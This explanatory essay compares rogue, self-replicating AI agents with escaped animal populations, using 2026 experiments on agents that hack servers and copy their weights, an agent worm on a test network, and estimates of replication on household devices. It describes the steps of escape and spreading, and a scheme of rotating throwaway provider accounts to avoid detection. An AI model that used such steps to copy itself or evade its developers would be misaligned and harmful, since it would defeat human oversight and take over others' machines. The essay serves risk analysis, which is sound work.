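# Where the comparison between rogue AI agents and escaped animals breaks down

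## What does comparing rogue AI agents with escaped animals lead us to expect?

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator. Writers on AI risk often compare such agents with escaped animals, such as stray dogs, feral pigs and invasive rabbits. The comparison is appealing because biologists know a good deal about how animal populations grow, what limits them and how to remove them, whereas, as far as anyone knows, no self-sustaining population of rogue agents exists yet. But readers who accept the comparison also accept assumptions, often unstated, about how fast rogue agents would multiply, what would limit them and how they could be removed, and these assumptions may be false for software.

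### Agents and their copies

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It might run commands on a computer, search the web, write messages or spend money, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The software that lets the model run commands, use tools and keep notes is called a harness. Inference, which means running the model to produce output, uses hardware and power for as long as it continues.

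An agent self-replicates when it sets up another working copy of itself that can do the same. The requirements depend on who holds the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the output.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on an open-weight model a single prompt and a target server with a deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, extract login details, move the weights and harness across, start inference on the new machine and confirm that the copy responded. Several Qwen models succeeded. The result is a weight-carrying copy, one that runs its own weights on the machine it occupies. No provider can cut it off, but it needs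 powerful hardware. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter model needed two.

Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves this way, because they have no access to their own weights. The researchers gave them Qwen's weights to copy instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 left behind a working copy of Qwen in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task. This has no close match among animals, because the "parent" and "offspring" were different models.

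An agent can also run without weights of its own. A provider-dependent copy consists of text files and a harness, and it rents its inference from a model provider. *Demons in the Walls* (Welborn, 2026) reprints a post in which the AI researcher Joshua Achiam imagines a program that keeps itself running with occasional calls to Claude, GPT and Grok models from throwaway accounts, so that no single company sees enough to recognise it. Such a copy needs almost no storage and could run on a cheap server, but it is vulnerable because the provider can close its account.

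### Domestic, stray, feral, wild

People sort animals by their tie to humans, and the same categories roughly fit AI agents. A domestic animal lives under an owner's care, and the matching agent works for an operator who pays for it, watches it and can stop it. A stray has lost its owner but still lives off people. The matching agent's operator has died or forgotten about it, but a bank card is still paying its bills. Feral animals descend from domestic stock and live without human care or control. A feral agent would likewise have no operator, and would get hold of its own hardware or earn the money to rent it. Wild animals have no domestic ancestors, and no agent fully matches them because every model starts with a training run by a developer. The nearest equivalent would be a line of agents whose traits owe more to competition among copies than to any developer's choices. Rana and Singh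 (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, commend a similar distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings.

The incidents of 2026 belong low on this ladder. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment. Agents have done the last two, but in October Sourbut still counted full escape as hypothetical. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described the missing step in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He said an agent could arrange to run on an outside company's hardware, where its developer could no longer unplug it. Achiam is less sure that this has yet to happen, and would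 not be terribly surprised if a few rogue AIs were already at large.

Some researchers object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the same reporter that the agents behind the summer's incidents did exactly what their training had rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. He may well be right, but the definition used here depends on whether an agent is under control, not on its motive. An agent can also be out of control while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Yoshua Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a system has to form its own subgoals to reach the goals people set for it.

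### What writers use the animals for

After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Perrigo (2026) used invasive species to understand the risks of an AI escape in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, published in TIME on 1 September. An invasive species is one that people have brought to a new place, where it spreads and does harm, so the comparison emphasizes what happens after the escape. In November, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez (2026) argued for thinking of AI as feral in *Is AI becoming feral?*.

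*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and outlive their owners, uses the comparison for legal reasons. It skips the category of stray and calls an agent feral once nobody is responsible for it. The law holds owners liable for the harm their animals do, but nobody is liable for the harm a feral animal does, so the public bears it. That harm can be great even when nothing malfunctions. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting. Hu and Fangting borrow remedies from wildlife law, including penalties for abandonment and bounties for capture. Their premise is partly real, since Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents that issue crypto tokens to pay for their own upkeep and that breed successors.

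Other writers compare AI with smaller organisms. In the essay *Ant Colonies in the Machine*, the software developer Houston (2026) compares swarms of small agents with foraging ants. Most attempts fail, but others follow the trails that worked, so the colony makes progress although no ant understands the operation. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they point to bacteria that survive antibiotics and pests that survive pesticides. They have since defended that warning in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) against a critic who considers AI still domesticated rather than feral.

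Achiam uses the comparison to ask an ecologist's questions about rogue AIs: how many there will be, what resources they might command and how anyone would detect them. He also suspects that ecology is the wrong frame. Evolution in nature is slow compared with daily life, he writes, but a population of rogue AIs might change all at once, as matter does in a phase transition.

### The arithmetic, and seven expectations

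Ecologists start from a simple sum:

change in numbers = (birth rate − death rate) × numbers

Both rates are numbers of events per individual over a period such as a year. An imaginary colony of 100 cats with 0.5 births and 0.3 deaths per cat per year gains 20 cats in the first year and 24 in the second, because by then there are 120 cats to breed. At those rates it doubles in a little under four years. But as the colony grows, food and shelter run short, and births fall or deaths rise. The population levels off at its carrying capacity, the size at which additions and losses balance.

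For agents, a birth is the start of a new working copy, and a death is when a copy stops for good because someone deletes it, a provider closes its account or its money runs out. But a stop may not be permanent. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent running on a blockchain only freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone who tops up the wallet can restart it, even decades later. Counting births and deaths also leaves out new escapes, which add to the population however badly the existing copies are doing.

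What people know of animals fills in the rest. Seven expectations come with the comparison, and each concerns some part of the sum.

1. Growth is slow enough to answer. A cat carries its litter for about nine weeks, and the kittens need several more months before they can breed. The generation time, meaning the average time from the start of one animal to the start of its offspring, therefore leaves a town council room to find the colony behind the hospital, hold a meeting about it and hire a trapper. Developers and governments would have similar room with agents.

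2. A few escapees usually fail. A lone parrot has no mate, and one cold winter can finish off a handful. Ecologists speak of an Allee effect when the members of a small population do worse because they are few; a strong one sets a size below which the population shrinks. One escaped agent would then be a nuisance, and only a mass escape a danger.

3. Behaviour changes only over generations. Individual animals learn, but lasting change in a population mostly has to wait for selection. Fruit flies are a fast case, and TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* reports meaningful evolutionary change in such quick breeders in fewer than ten generations. (The essay's own point is that AIs could adapt faster still.) A trap that works this year should work next year too.

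4. The animals do not plan against those hunting them. A boar may learn to avoid the trap that caught its sister. It cannot read the trapper's email or wait for the programme's funding to lapse. The death rate therefore depends mostly on how hard and how well people hunt.

5. Food and space cap numbers. An island feeds only so many goats, and a surveyor can make a fair guess at the figure before the goats get there.

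6. Removing them faster than they breed ends the matter. Suppose trappers take 25 of every hundred cats a year from the imaginary colony, on top of the natural deaths. A yearly gain of 20 per hundred becomes a loss of 5, and if the trappers keep up that rate the colony will eventually disappear, though it needs more than thirteen years just to halve. Eradication, the removal of every last member, becomes a question of money and patience.

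7. Without human support they dwindle. Strays live on scraps, bins and people who put out food, and many starve when these go. Achiam expects much the same of any rogue AIs that exist today: he doubts that they would last long without substantial human help.

All seven expectations are reassuring, which is odd, given that several of the writers who bring up animals mean to alarm. Even for animals, they are only rules of thumb. A few founders can establish a large population, as in Australia, where the rabbits descend largely from about two dozen that one landowner imported in 1859. The seventh expectation fits strays much better than feral animals, which by definition survive without human help.

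### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that they are similar in some further way. Such an argument can make its conclusion more or less probable but cannot guarantee it. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a match between the systems of relations among the parts, not between the parts themselves, so physical differences between agents and animals are no objection to the comparison.

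The usual way to lay out such an argument comes from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote about analogies in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of features that both systems have, the negative analogy of features that only one has, and the neutral analogy of features whose status is not yet settled. For cats and agents, the positive analogy includes reproducing and using resources to keep going. The negative analogy includes pregnancy, the need for a mate, and having a body that is in one place at a time. Whether agents would dwindle without human support belongs to the neutral analogy. These unsettled features are the reason to use an analogy, because they are the only ones from which we could learn something new.

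A long list of similarities does not settle a neutral item. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can share many properties without giving any reason to expect a particular further one, so the argument needs extra premises. In his 2010 book on analogical arguments, Paul Bartha argued that these premises must establish what connects the shared features to the conclusion in the familiar case, and that no important difference breaks this connection in the new one.

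Comparing rogue agents with escaped cats gives us no reason to expect the agents to multiply slowly. Pregnancy and kittenhood slow the growth of cat populations, and agents have neither, so other similarities between cats and agents don't support this expectation. Agents might still multiply slowly, perhaps because large files take hours to move or suitable machines are hard to find, but the evidence would have to come from files and machines. The comparison with goats gives better support for expecting a limit on numbers. Goat populations level off because each goat eats part of a limited supply, and each running copy of an agent also takes up hardware and power that nothing else can use at the same time. However, we can't use goats to estimate how high that limit is for agents.

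Some philosophers doubt that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad, and think that only facts about the particular subject can justify the inference. In practice, they would have to do much the same work as Bartha's test requires, which is to find out what causes each result in animals and then check whether the same cause is present in agents.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people concerned with AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies. He accepts that an analogy can explain an idea or show that something is logically possible. But he objects that audiences mistake analogies for arguments and come away wrongly thinking they have been given a model of how AI will behave.

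Barnett's best example is a comparison, passed on by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could still maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature could turn on its keeper. It doesn't show that AI probably will, because that conclusion depends entirely on the choice of animal, and a retriever would be just as justified a choice and suggest the opposite. He adds that people who worry about AI readily criticize comparisons with toasters and Google Maps but are much less critical of their own.

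The objection applies fully to escaped animals, because what we expect of rogue agents depends on which animal we have in mind. We would expect them to spread out of control if we were thinking of rabbits in Australia, but to soon run short of what they need to survive if we were thinking of a lost retriever.

The best reply to Barnett seems to be that he has no real alternative to offer. Nobody has a detailed mechanical theory of systems that do not yet exist, so any forecast about them relies partly on intuition. Barnett pictured AIs entering society as products that people shape, inspect and select. He based this on what he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which, according to the reply, is informal reasoning with its comparisons hidden. An open analogy at least lets other people see the argument and criticize it. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of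 Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the reply some support by treating the use of analogies to suggest ideas as related to, and not entirely separable from, their use to justify conclusions.

For rogue agents, though, the reply has become somewhat weaker since 2024. Researchers can now measure how long an agent takes to copy itself, how often it fails and how much the hardware for a copy costs. The detailed arguments Barnett asked for are now possible for several of the seven expectations, and where they exist they should replace the comparison with animals. Such arguments are much scarcer on questions such as what a large population of agents would do if everyone left it alone. On those questions, the comparison is still among the few things anyone can reason from, and Bartha's test matters most.

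## How long does an agent take to multiply, compared with an animal?

Agents don't have to gestate or grow up, but they still take time to multiply. An agent that carries its own weights must reach a machine able to run them, move the weights there, start inference and get the new copy to begin copying itself. People who imagine agents multiplying instantly are usually thinking only of copying the weights. Three experiments in 2026 measured times or rates for more of the cycle, although each made some part of it easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

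### Moving the weights

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) the model has and how much space each one takes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, 27 billion parameters fill about 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is ordinary between data centres, can transfer the file in 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes 6 hours.

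| Model file | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion parameters, about 8 bits each | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |

Engineers often store parameters at 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which shortens the transfer time in proportion but usually loses some quality. Air and colleagues measured the 119 gigabytes in the last row for the larger Qwen model in their hacking experiment. All these times are for a line that nothing else is using.

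The parent does not have to send the file. In a minority of successful runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested had the new machine download the weights from Hugging Face, having worked out that the model was public. Nobody had suggested it to them. A copy can therefore arrive quickly even when its parent sits behind a slow home connection, whereas a kitten's whole body has to come from its mother. (A provider-dependent copy has almost nothing to transfer.)

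Still, model weights are very large by the standards of malicious software. The Slammer worm of January 2003 fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. A 54-gigabyte model is more than 100 million times as large as that packet. An AI agent that carries its weights is therefore one of the slowest self-spreading programs anyone has tried.

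### Making the copy work

To multiply, an agent has to get the copied model running as well as transfer its weights. It has to install software that suits the particular graphics processor, load the weights and deal with any errors. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 got Qwen's weights onto the target machine in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of those ended with a model that answered a request. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred its own weights less often, in 27 of 48 runs, but produced a working copy more often, in 16.

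In 2025 researchers were mostly still testing such steps one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covered obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would score above 50%. The tests also didn't require a model to complete the steps in sequence. In a separate 2025 experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did copy itself in 70% of attempts, after the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

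Air and colleagues combined the steps in an experiment published through the research group Palisade in May 2026, and required the agent to gain access itself. The rates below exclude refusals, and those for Claude and GPT are again for copies of Qwen.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 4 | 13% |
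| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The gain from one release to the next was large, and most of it came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so the newer model was mainly better at turning a captured machine into a working copy. The largest Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, but anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

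To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers rented four machines from cloud providers and started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of them, in Canada, with a single prompt. It set up a working copy in the United States, which set one up in Finland, which set one up in India. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers give 30 to 60 minutes as the general range. If the machines had 1-gigabit connections, transferring the model file took only about 7 of those 54 minutes.

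This time is for a successful chain, with a suitable machine ready at every hop. The researchers had put one simple security flaw on each machine and given the agent the next machine's name in its prompt. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to soft jelly. He thought that even a medium level of monitoring in a real company might make the results much less frightening. Air and colleagues concede much of this. They tested no defences such as intrusion detection, and they expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, insecure servers with powerful graphics processors, a search their experiment did not time.

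In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts also said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This is a good objection for the largest models, but it is weaker for a 54-gigabyte file, especially inside a company that works with AI and routinely moves such files. But those companies also have good reason to notice when somebody else is running jobs on their expensive processors.

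### From copying time to doubling time

When the net rate *r*, births minus deaths, stays steady, growth is exponential, and

doubling time = ln 2 / *r*

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. A population with a net rate of 0.1 per day doubles in about 7 days.

Each Qwen copy in the chain made one successor, so the number of agents grew by one with each hop instead of doubling. There were four agents after three hops, and at that pace there would have been about 28 after a day. The number would double every 54 minutes only if every copy, old and new, kept setting up another one that often. Nearly 27 doublings fit in a day, which would turn one agent into about 100 million.

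A population of 100 million copies could not exist, because each copy would need a data-centre processor like the one in the experiment, and manufacturers have almost certainly never built that many. An intruder could get into far fewer machines. If the number were 10,000, to take an illustrative figure, a population that doubles every 54 minutes would fill them all in 12 hours.

Failures would slow the agent's growth. If a third of attempts succeed, as with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each attempt takes 54 minutes whether or not it works, the population grows by a third per round and doubles in about 2 hours and 10 minutes. Copies of the agent would then occupy all 10,000 machines in a little over a day. At a success rate of 6%, the largest Qwen model's rate at the third hop of a similar chain, doubling takes nearly 11 hours and occupying all the machines takes about six days.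 The agent could speed this up by working on several machines at once, much as a cat has several kittens in a litter, limited only by its own processor and connection.

So in any of these cases, suitable machines run out long before copying speed limits the population. From then on, growth depends on how often new machines become available. The same is true from the start if suitable machines are hard to find. If an agent needs ten days to find one, cutting the transfer from 6 hours to 7 minutes would shorten the whole cycle by only about 2%.

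### A week on a network of 33 machines

An experiment at the University of Toronto came closer to including the search. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. It resembled a company's network, with Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released an agent on the network and left it alone for seven days.

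The agent ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. When it captured a machine with such a processor, it installed another copy of the model. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent inference requests to a copy of the model on a stronger machine. In an average run, the agent gained full control of 23.1 machines and replicated to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The average run reached 5.1 generations, and the deepest reached seven.

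To get a doubling time from this, treat the run as steady growth from one machine to 20.4 in seven days:

*r* = ln 20.4 / 7 = 3.02 / 7 = 0.43 per day

doubling time = 0.693 / 0.43 = 1.6 days

The doubling time of 1.6 days is an average over a week in which growth cannot have been steady. Exponential growth needs a supply of targets that does not run down, but only about 13 machines were left by the end, presumably the harder ones, so the worm must have spread faster at first and more slowly later. If it had reached its twentieth machine on the fourth day, for example, it would have doubled about every 0.9 days until then and hardly grown in the last three. On a much bigger network with equally weak machines, it would probably have kept up its early pace for longer, so 1.6 days is better treated as an upper limit on the early doubling time than as an estimate of it.

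Even so, the worm's five generations in seven days come to about 1.4 days per generation, more than thirty times as long as the 54 minutes for the chain of Qwen copies. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and harnesses. The most likely reason for the gap is that this test included more of the cycle, which makes growth look slower. The worm had to work out for itself which of many different machines were weak and how.

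The test still made spreading easier in some ways. The researchers made sure that there were weaknesses to find, and a purpose-built harness supplied technical knowledge that the model lacked. But they also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so it isn't clear whether it would spread faster or slower on a real network. The count of 20.4 also includes both machines that ran the model and machines that depended on them. Fewer copies carried the weights and could have continued alone, and the rate at which these multiplied can't be worked out from the average.

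### Television boxes

Both experiments needed at least some machines with powerful graphics processors, which are scarce and often watched. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at cheap household devices, which exist in the millions and which hardly anyone watches. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded on 12 October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expected such a population to be hard to shut down but slow to grow, with a doubling time of days.

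None of their tests covered the whole cycle on its own. To find out whether a useful model could run on such hardware at all, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, it would take about 6 minutes to write a 100-word message and would produce about 34,000 tokens in a full day.

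In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model started inference on eight of the nine kinds of hardware it was tested on, which ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a desktop gaming card. The researchers then asked models to carry out the whole cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

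The doubling time of days is therefore an estimate, which the researchers did not observe directly. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), explains where it comes from. The researchers took the amount of computation that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model spends on getting inference running on a new device, and worked out how long this would take at the speed of real television boxes. The answer was 28 to 51 hours. Finding the device, getting into it and moving the weights would come on top. Unsuccessful attempts would lengthen the time further, although practice would help: when each copy left notes and code for the next, the success rate at starting inference rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% by the sixth. (Letting the small model ask a stronger one for advice made little difference, because it often did not know what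 to ask.)

A slow start can still lead to a large population within weeks. 爱范儿 gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of captured household devices that had more than 2 million members at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, those devices could hold about 133,000 copies. One copy would need 17 doublings to reach that number, or roughly three to five weeks at 28 to 51 hours per doubling. This estimate is optimistic for the agents, because the 28 to 51 hours are set-up times for a smaller model than the one that needed 15 boxes, and they cover only one step.

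Critics responded within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the tests were "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at The Register. The Anthropic post says that its results are an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing password. It also says that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it.

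Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a model running on television boxes and spreading from them. The models small enough for the boxes could not complete the cycle, and the one that did ran on a separate server. But only some of his objections affect the estimate of speed. A copy takes just as long whether an agent was told to spread or does so for reasons of its own. The missing password matters a great deal, because it removed the step likely to fail most often from the test. The separate server also matters, because it kept slow hardware out of the only test of the full cycle. Real growth would probably be slower than the set-up times suggest, perhaps much slower.

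There is separate reason to doubt that small models are only months away. Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, though according to The Dispute Index, they call this a rough estimate. They extrapolate from a general index of ability. A small model might match GLM-5.2's score on that index and still lose track partway through a long series of steps, as small models did in these tests.

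### Pigs, cats and rats

Animal growth rates vary with food, weather and hunting, so each rate below describes one case rather than the species in general.

Feral pigs are famous for breeding fast. Wildlife researchers have estimated that their numbers in Texas grew by about a fifth per year despite heavy hunting, fast enough to double in a little under four years. Elsewhere, a pig population can nearly double in a single year if the season is very good.

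Marion Island, in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean, has an unusually clear record of how fast cats multiply. People brought five cats there in 1949 to control mice at a weather station, and by 1977 there were about 3,400. The population grew by a factor of 680 in 28 years, so *r* is ln 680 / 28, or 0.23 per year, and the doubling time is 3 years. The cats had plenty of seabirds to eat and no predators, so few feral cat populations are likely to grow much faster for that long.

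Brown rats multiply much faster. Ecologists have calculated a maximum growth rate of about 0.015 per day from laboratory colonies with ample food, enough to double the population every 46 days. Rats in a city or on a farm seldom have such good conditions, though a population recovering from a poisoning campaign can grow fast for a few months.

| Population | Net rate *r* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
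| Feral pigs in Texas | 0.18 per year | 3.8 years |
| Feral cats on Marion Island, 1949–1977 | 0.23 per year | 3 years |
| Brown rats in the laboratory | 0.015 per day | 46 days |
| Agents on television boxes, estimate of Zhou and Freeman | not measured | days |
| Worm of Guan and colleagues, weekly average | 0.43 per day | 1.6 days |
| Qwen copies of Air and colleagues, if each kept copying without failure | 18 per day | 54 minutes |

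The animal figures mostly come from free-living populations, while the agent figures all come from tests in which researchers supplied the targets. Nobody has measured how fast agents multiply among machines whose owners are trying to keep them out. If suitable machines were hard enough to find, agents could multiply more slowly than rats, or not at all. But the discovery of a new security flaw could end that shortage, whereas the length of a cat's pregnancy is set by its biology.

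How much a doubling time matters depends on how long people take to respond. A population left alone for a time *t* grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*d*, where *d* is its doubling time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In ten days, the cats of Marion Island increased by less than 1%, and even well-fed rats would increase by only about 16%. Guan and colleagues' worm would multiply more than seventyfold on a network big enough to sustain its average rate. A town council can leave a cat colony until next month's meeting and find it almost unchanged, but a company that waited that long to deal with the worm could face a far larger population.

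The comparison with animals therefore makes the time available to respond seem longer than it is, although agents don't copy themselves instantly either. If their number doubles every day or two, someone who is already watching and has the authority to act has time to respond, but there is almost no time to first notice the problem and then decide who should handle it.

### Thousands at once

All these doubling times describe populations that grow by each member producing others, but an operator with 5,000 idle processors can also start 5,000 instances of the same model at once, because each processor loads the same file from storage. All of them could be working within an hour. Growing from one to 5,000 takes a little over 12 doublings, which is 11 hours at the pace of the Qwen chain, about 20 days at the worm's average and 37 years for the Marion Island cats.

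There can also be more agents than copies of the weights. Software for running models handles many requests together, so one copy can serve many agents, each with its own harness and task. In Guan and colleagues' worm, outposts on weak machines shared the models on stronger ones. In a data centre, an operator could multiply agents this way without copying the large weights file.

Such agents are not rogue when they start, since the operator can still stop them. But if a group of that size escaped control together, the rogue population would start in the thousands. Importers can also bring in thousands of animals at once, but somebody must have bred them first. In the ecologist's sum, these agents would count as new escapes, not births. A single release could add more agents in an hour than the existing copies had produced in weeks.

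## Can a single surviving copy start the population again?

If thousands of agents escaped, most could be lost and enough would still remain to multiply. But there may be only a single copy, either because only one escaped or because a clean-up missed one. A lone animal usually leaves no descendants, so people expect a few escapees to fail. Whether agents would fail too depends on why animals do, because some of the causes have no counterpart in software.

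### Why small groups of animals die out

Most populations introduced to a new place disappear within a few generations. According to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, establishment rates range from 10% for invasive weeds to 30% for releases meant to conserve a species or control a pest. People choose the sites of planned releases carefully, so bad habitat can't explain most of those failures. The small size of the introduced group explains much of the failure rate.

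Animals that reproduce sexually have to find a mate. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which researchers tethered virgin female moths to trees for a day. Where males were scarce, the females usually stayed unmated. Timing makes mating even less likely, because males tend to emerge slightly before females and may have wandered out of range of the females' scent by the time the females appear.

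The descendants of a few founders also have to mate with relatives. Their young are then more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant that does little damage singly, so fewer survive. How much this matters varies. North America's gypsy moths descend from a few egg masses that Étienne Léopold Trouvelot brought to Massachusetts. Some of the insects escaped from his backyard in 1869. More than a century later their genetic variation was still extremely low, yet they have spread about 1,600 kilometres west.

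A small group can also die out through bad luck. If five animals arrive and each is equally likely to be male or female, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex. One flood can drown a group that lives in a single valley. *The spread of non‐native species* treats such accidents as major factors in success when only a few individuals arrive.

Some species need to be in large groups to feed. Spruce bark beetles, for example, overcome a tree's defences by attacking it together. American port inspectors intercepted the beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, but it had still not established itself in North America when Tobin and colleagues wrote their paper.

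Scarce mates and lost cooperation both cause an Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague found that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. An Allee effect lowers the average number of young each animal leaves, but bad luck can wipe out a small group even when that average is high.

The gypsy moth provides the best-measured Allee effect. Moths reach Washington State now and then as stowaways on household goods, and officials catch the males in scented traps. Between 1974 and 1996 the traps revealed 192 possible colonies, of which 162 died out although nobody treated them. Where the traps caught no more than two moths each, 80% of the colonies failed. At five or six moths per trap half of them failed, and above that almost none did. (Some of the smallest "colonies" may have been a single stray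 male.)

In *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* (2006), Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues used data from Virginia and West Virginia to estimate that a colony was more likely to shrink than to grow below a threshold of about 17 moths per trap. This threshold varies by region and year. In *Spatiotemporal Variability in Allee Effects of Invading Gypsy Moth Populations* (2020), Walter, Grayson and colleagues divided the edge of the moth's range into 11 regions and followed them for two decades. In eight regions the long-run threshold was between zero and about 12 moths per trap, and in the other three, colonies tended to shrink at every density. Every region also had years with no threshold.

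### How many founders are enough?

The number of animals released is one of the few reliable predictors of whether a species will establish itself. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 56 studies and found that larger founding groups were more likely to succeed in every subset of the data. In the experiments with the most detailed data, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11. If ten animals had a 20% chance, a hundred would have about a 73% chance. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 founders. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise keeping accidental releases below ten animals, but warn that even this doesn't remove the risk.

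Conservationists use a much larger number, the minimum viable population. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011, *Minimum viable populations*). He called both figures arbitrary, and later researchers mostly used a 95% chance over 50 to 100 years. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007, *Minimum viable population size*) collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them all to a 99% chance of survival over 40 generations. The median was 4,169 individuals.

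Traill and colleagues multiplied an estimate by about 3.4 if the original calculation had ignored inbreeding, and by about 1.5 if it had ignored catastrophes, which gives a rough idea of how much each danger matters. Flather and colleagues object that the statistical model behind these factors explained only about 6% of the variation among estimates, and they doubt that any one number could serve all species. Defenders replied in *Minimum viable population size* (2011) that it would be unwise to ignore the concept because it is imperfect.

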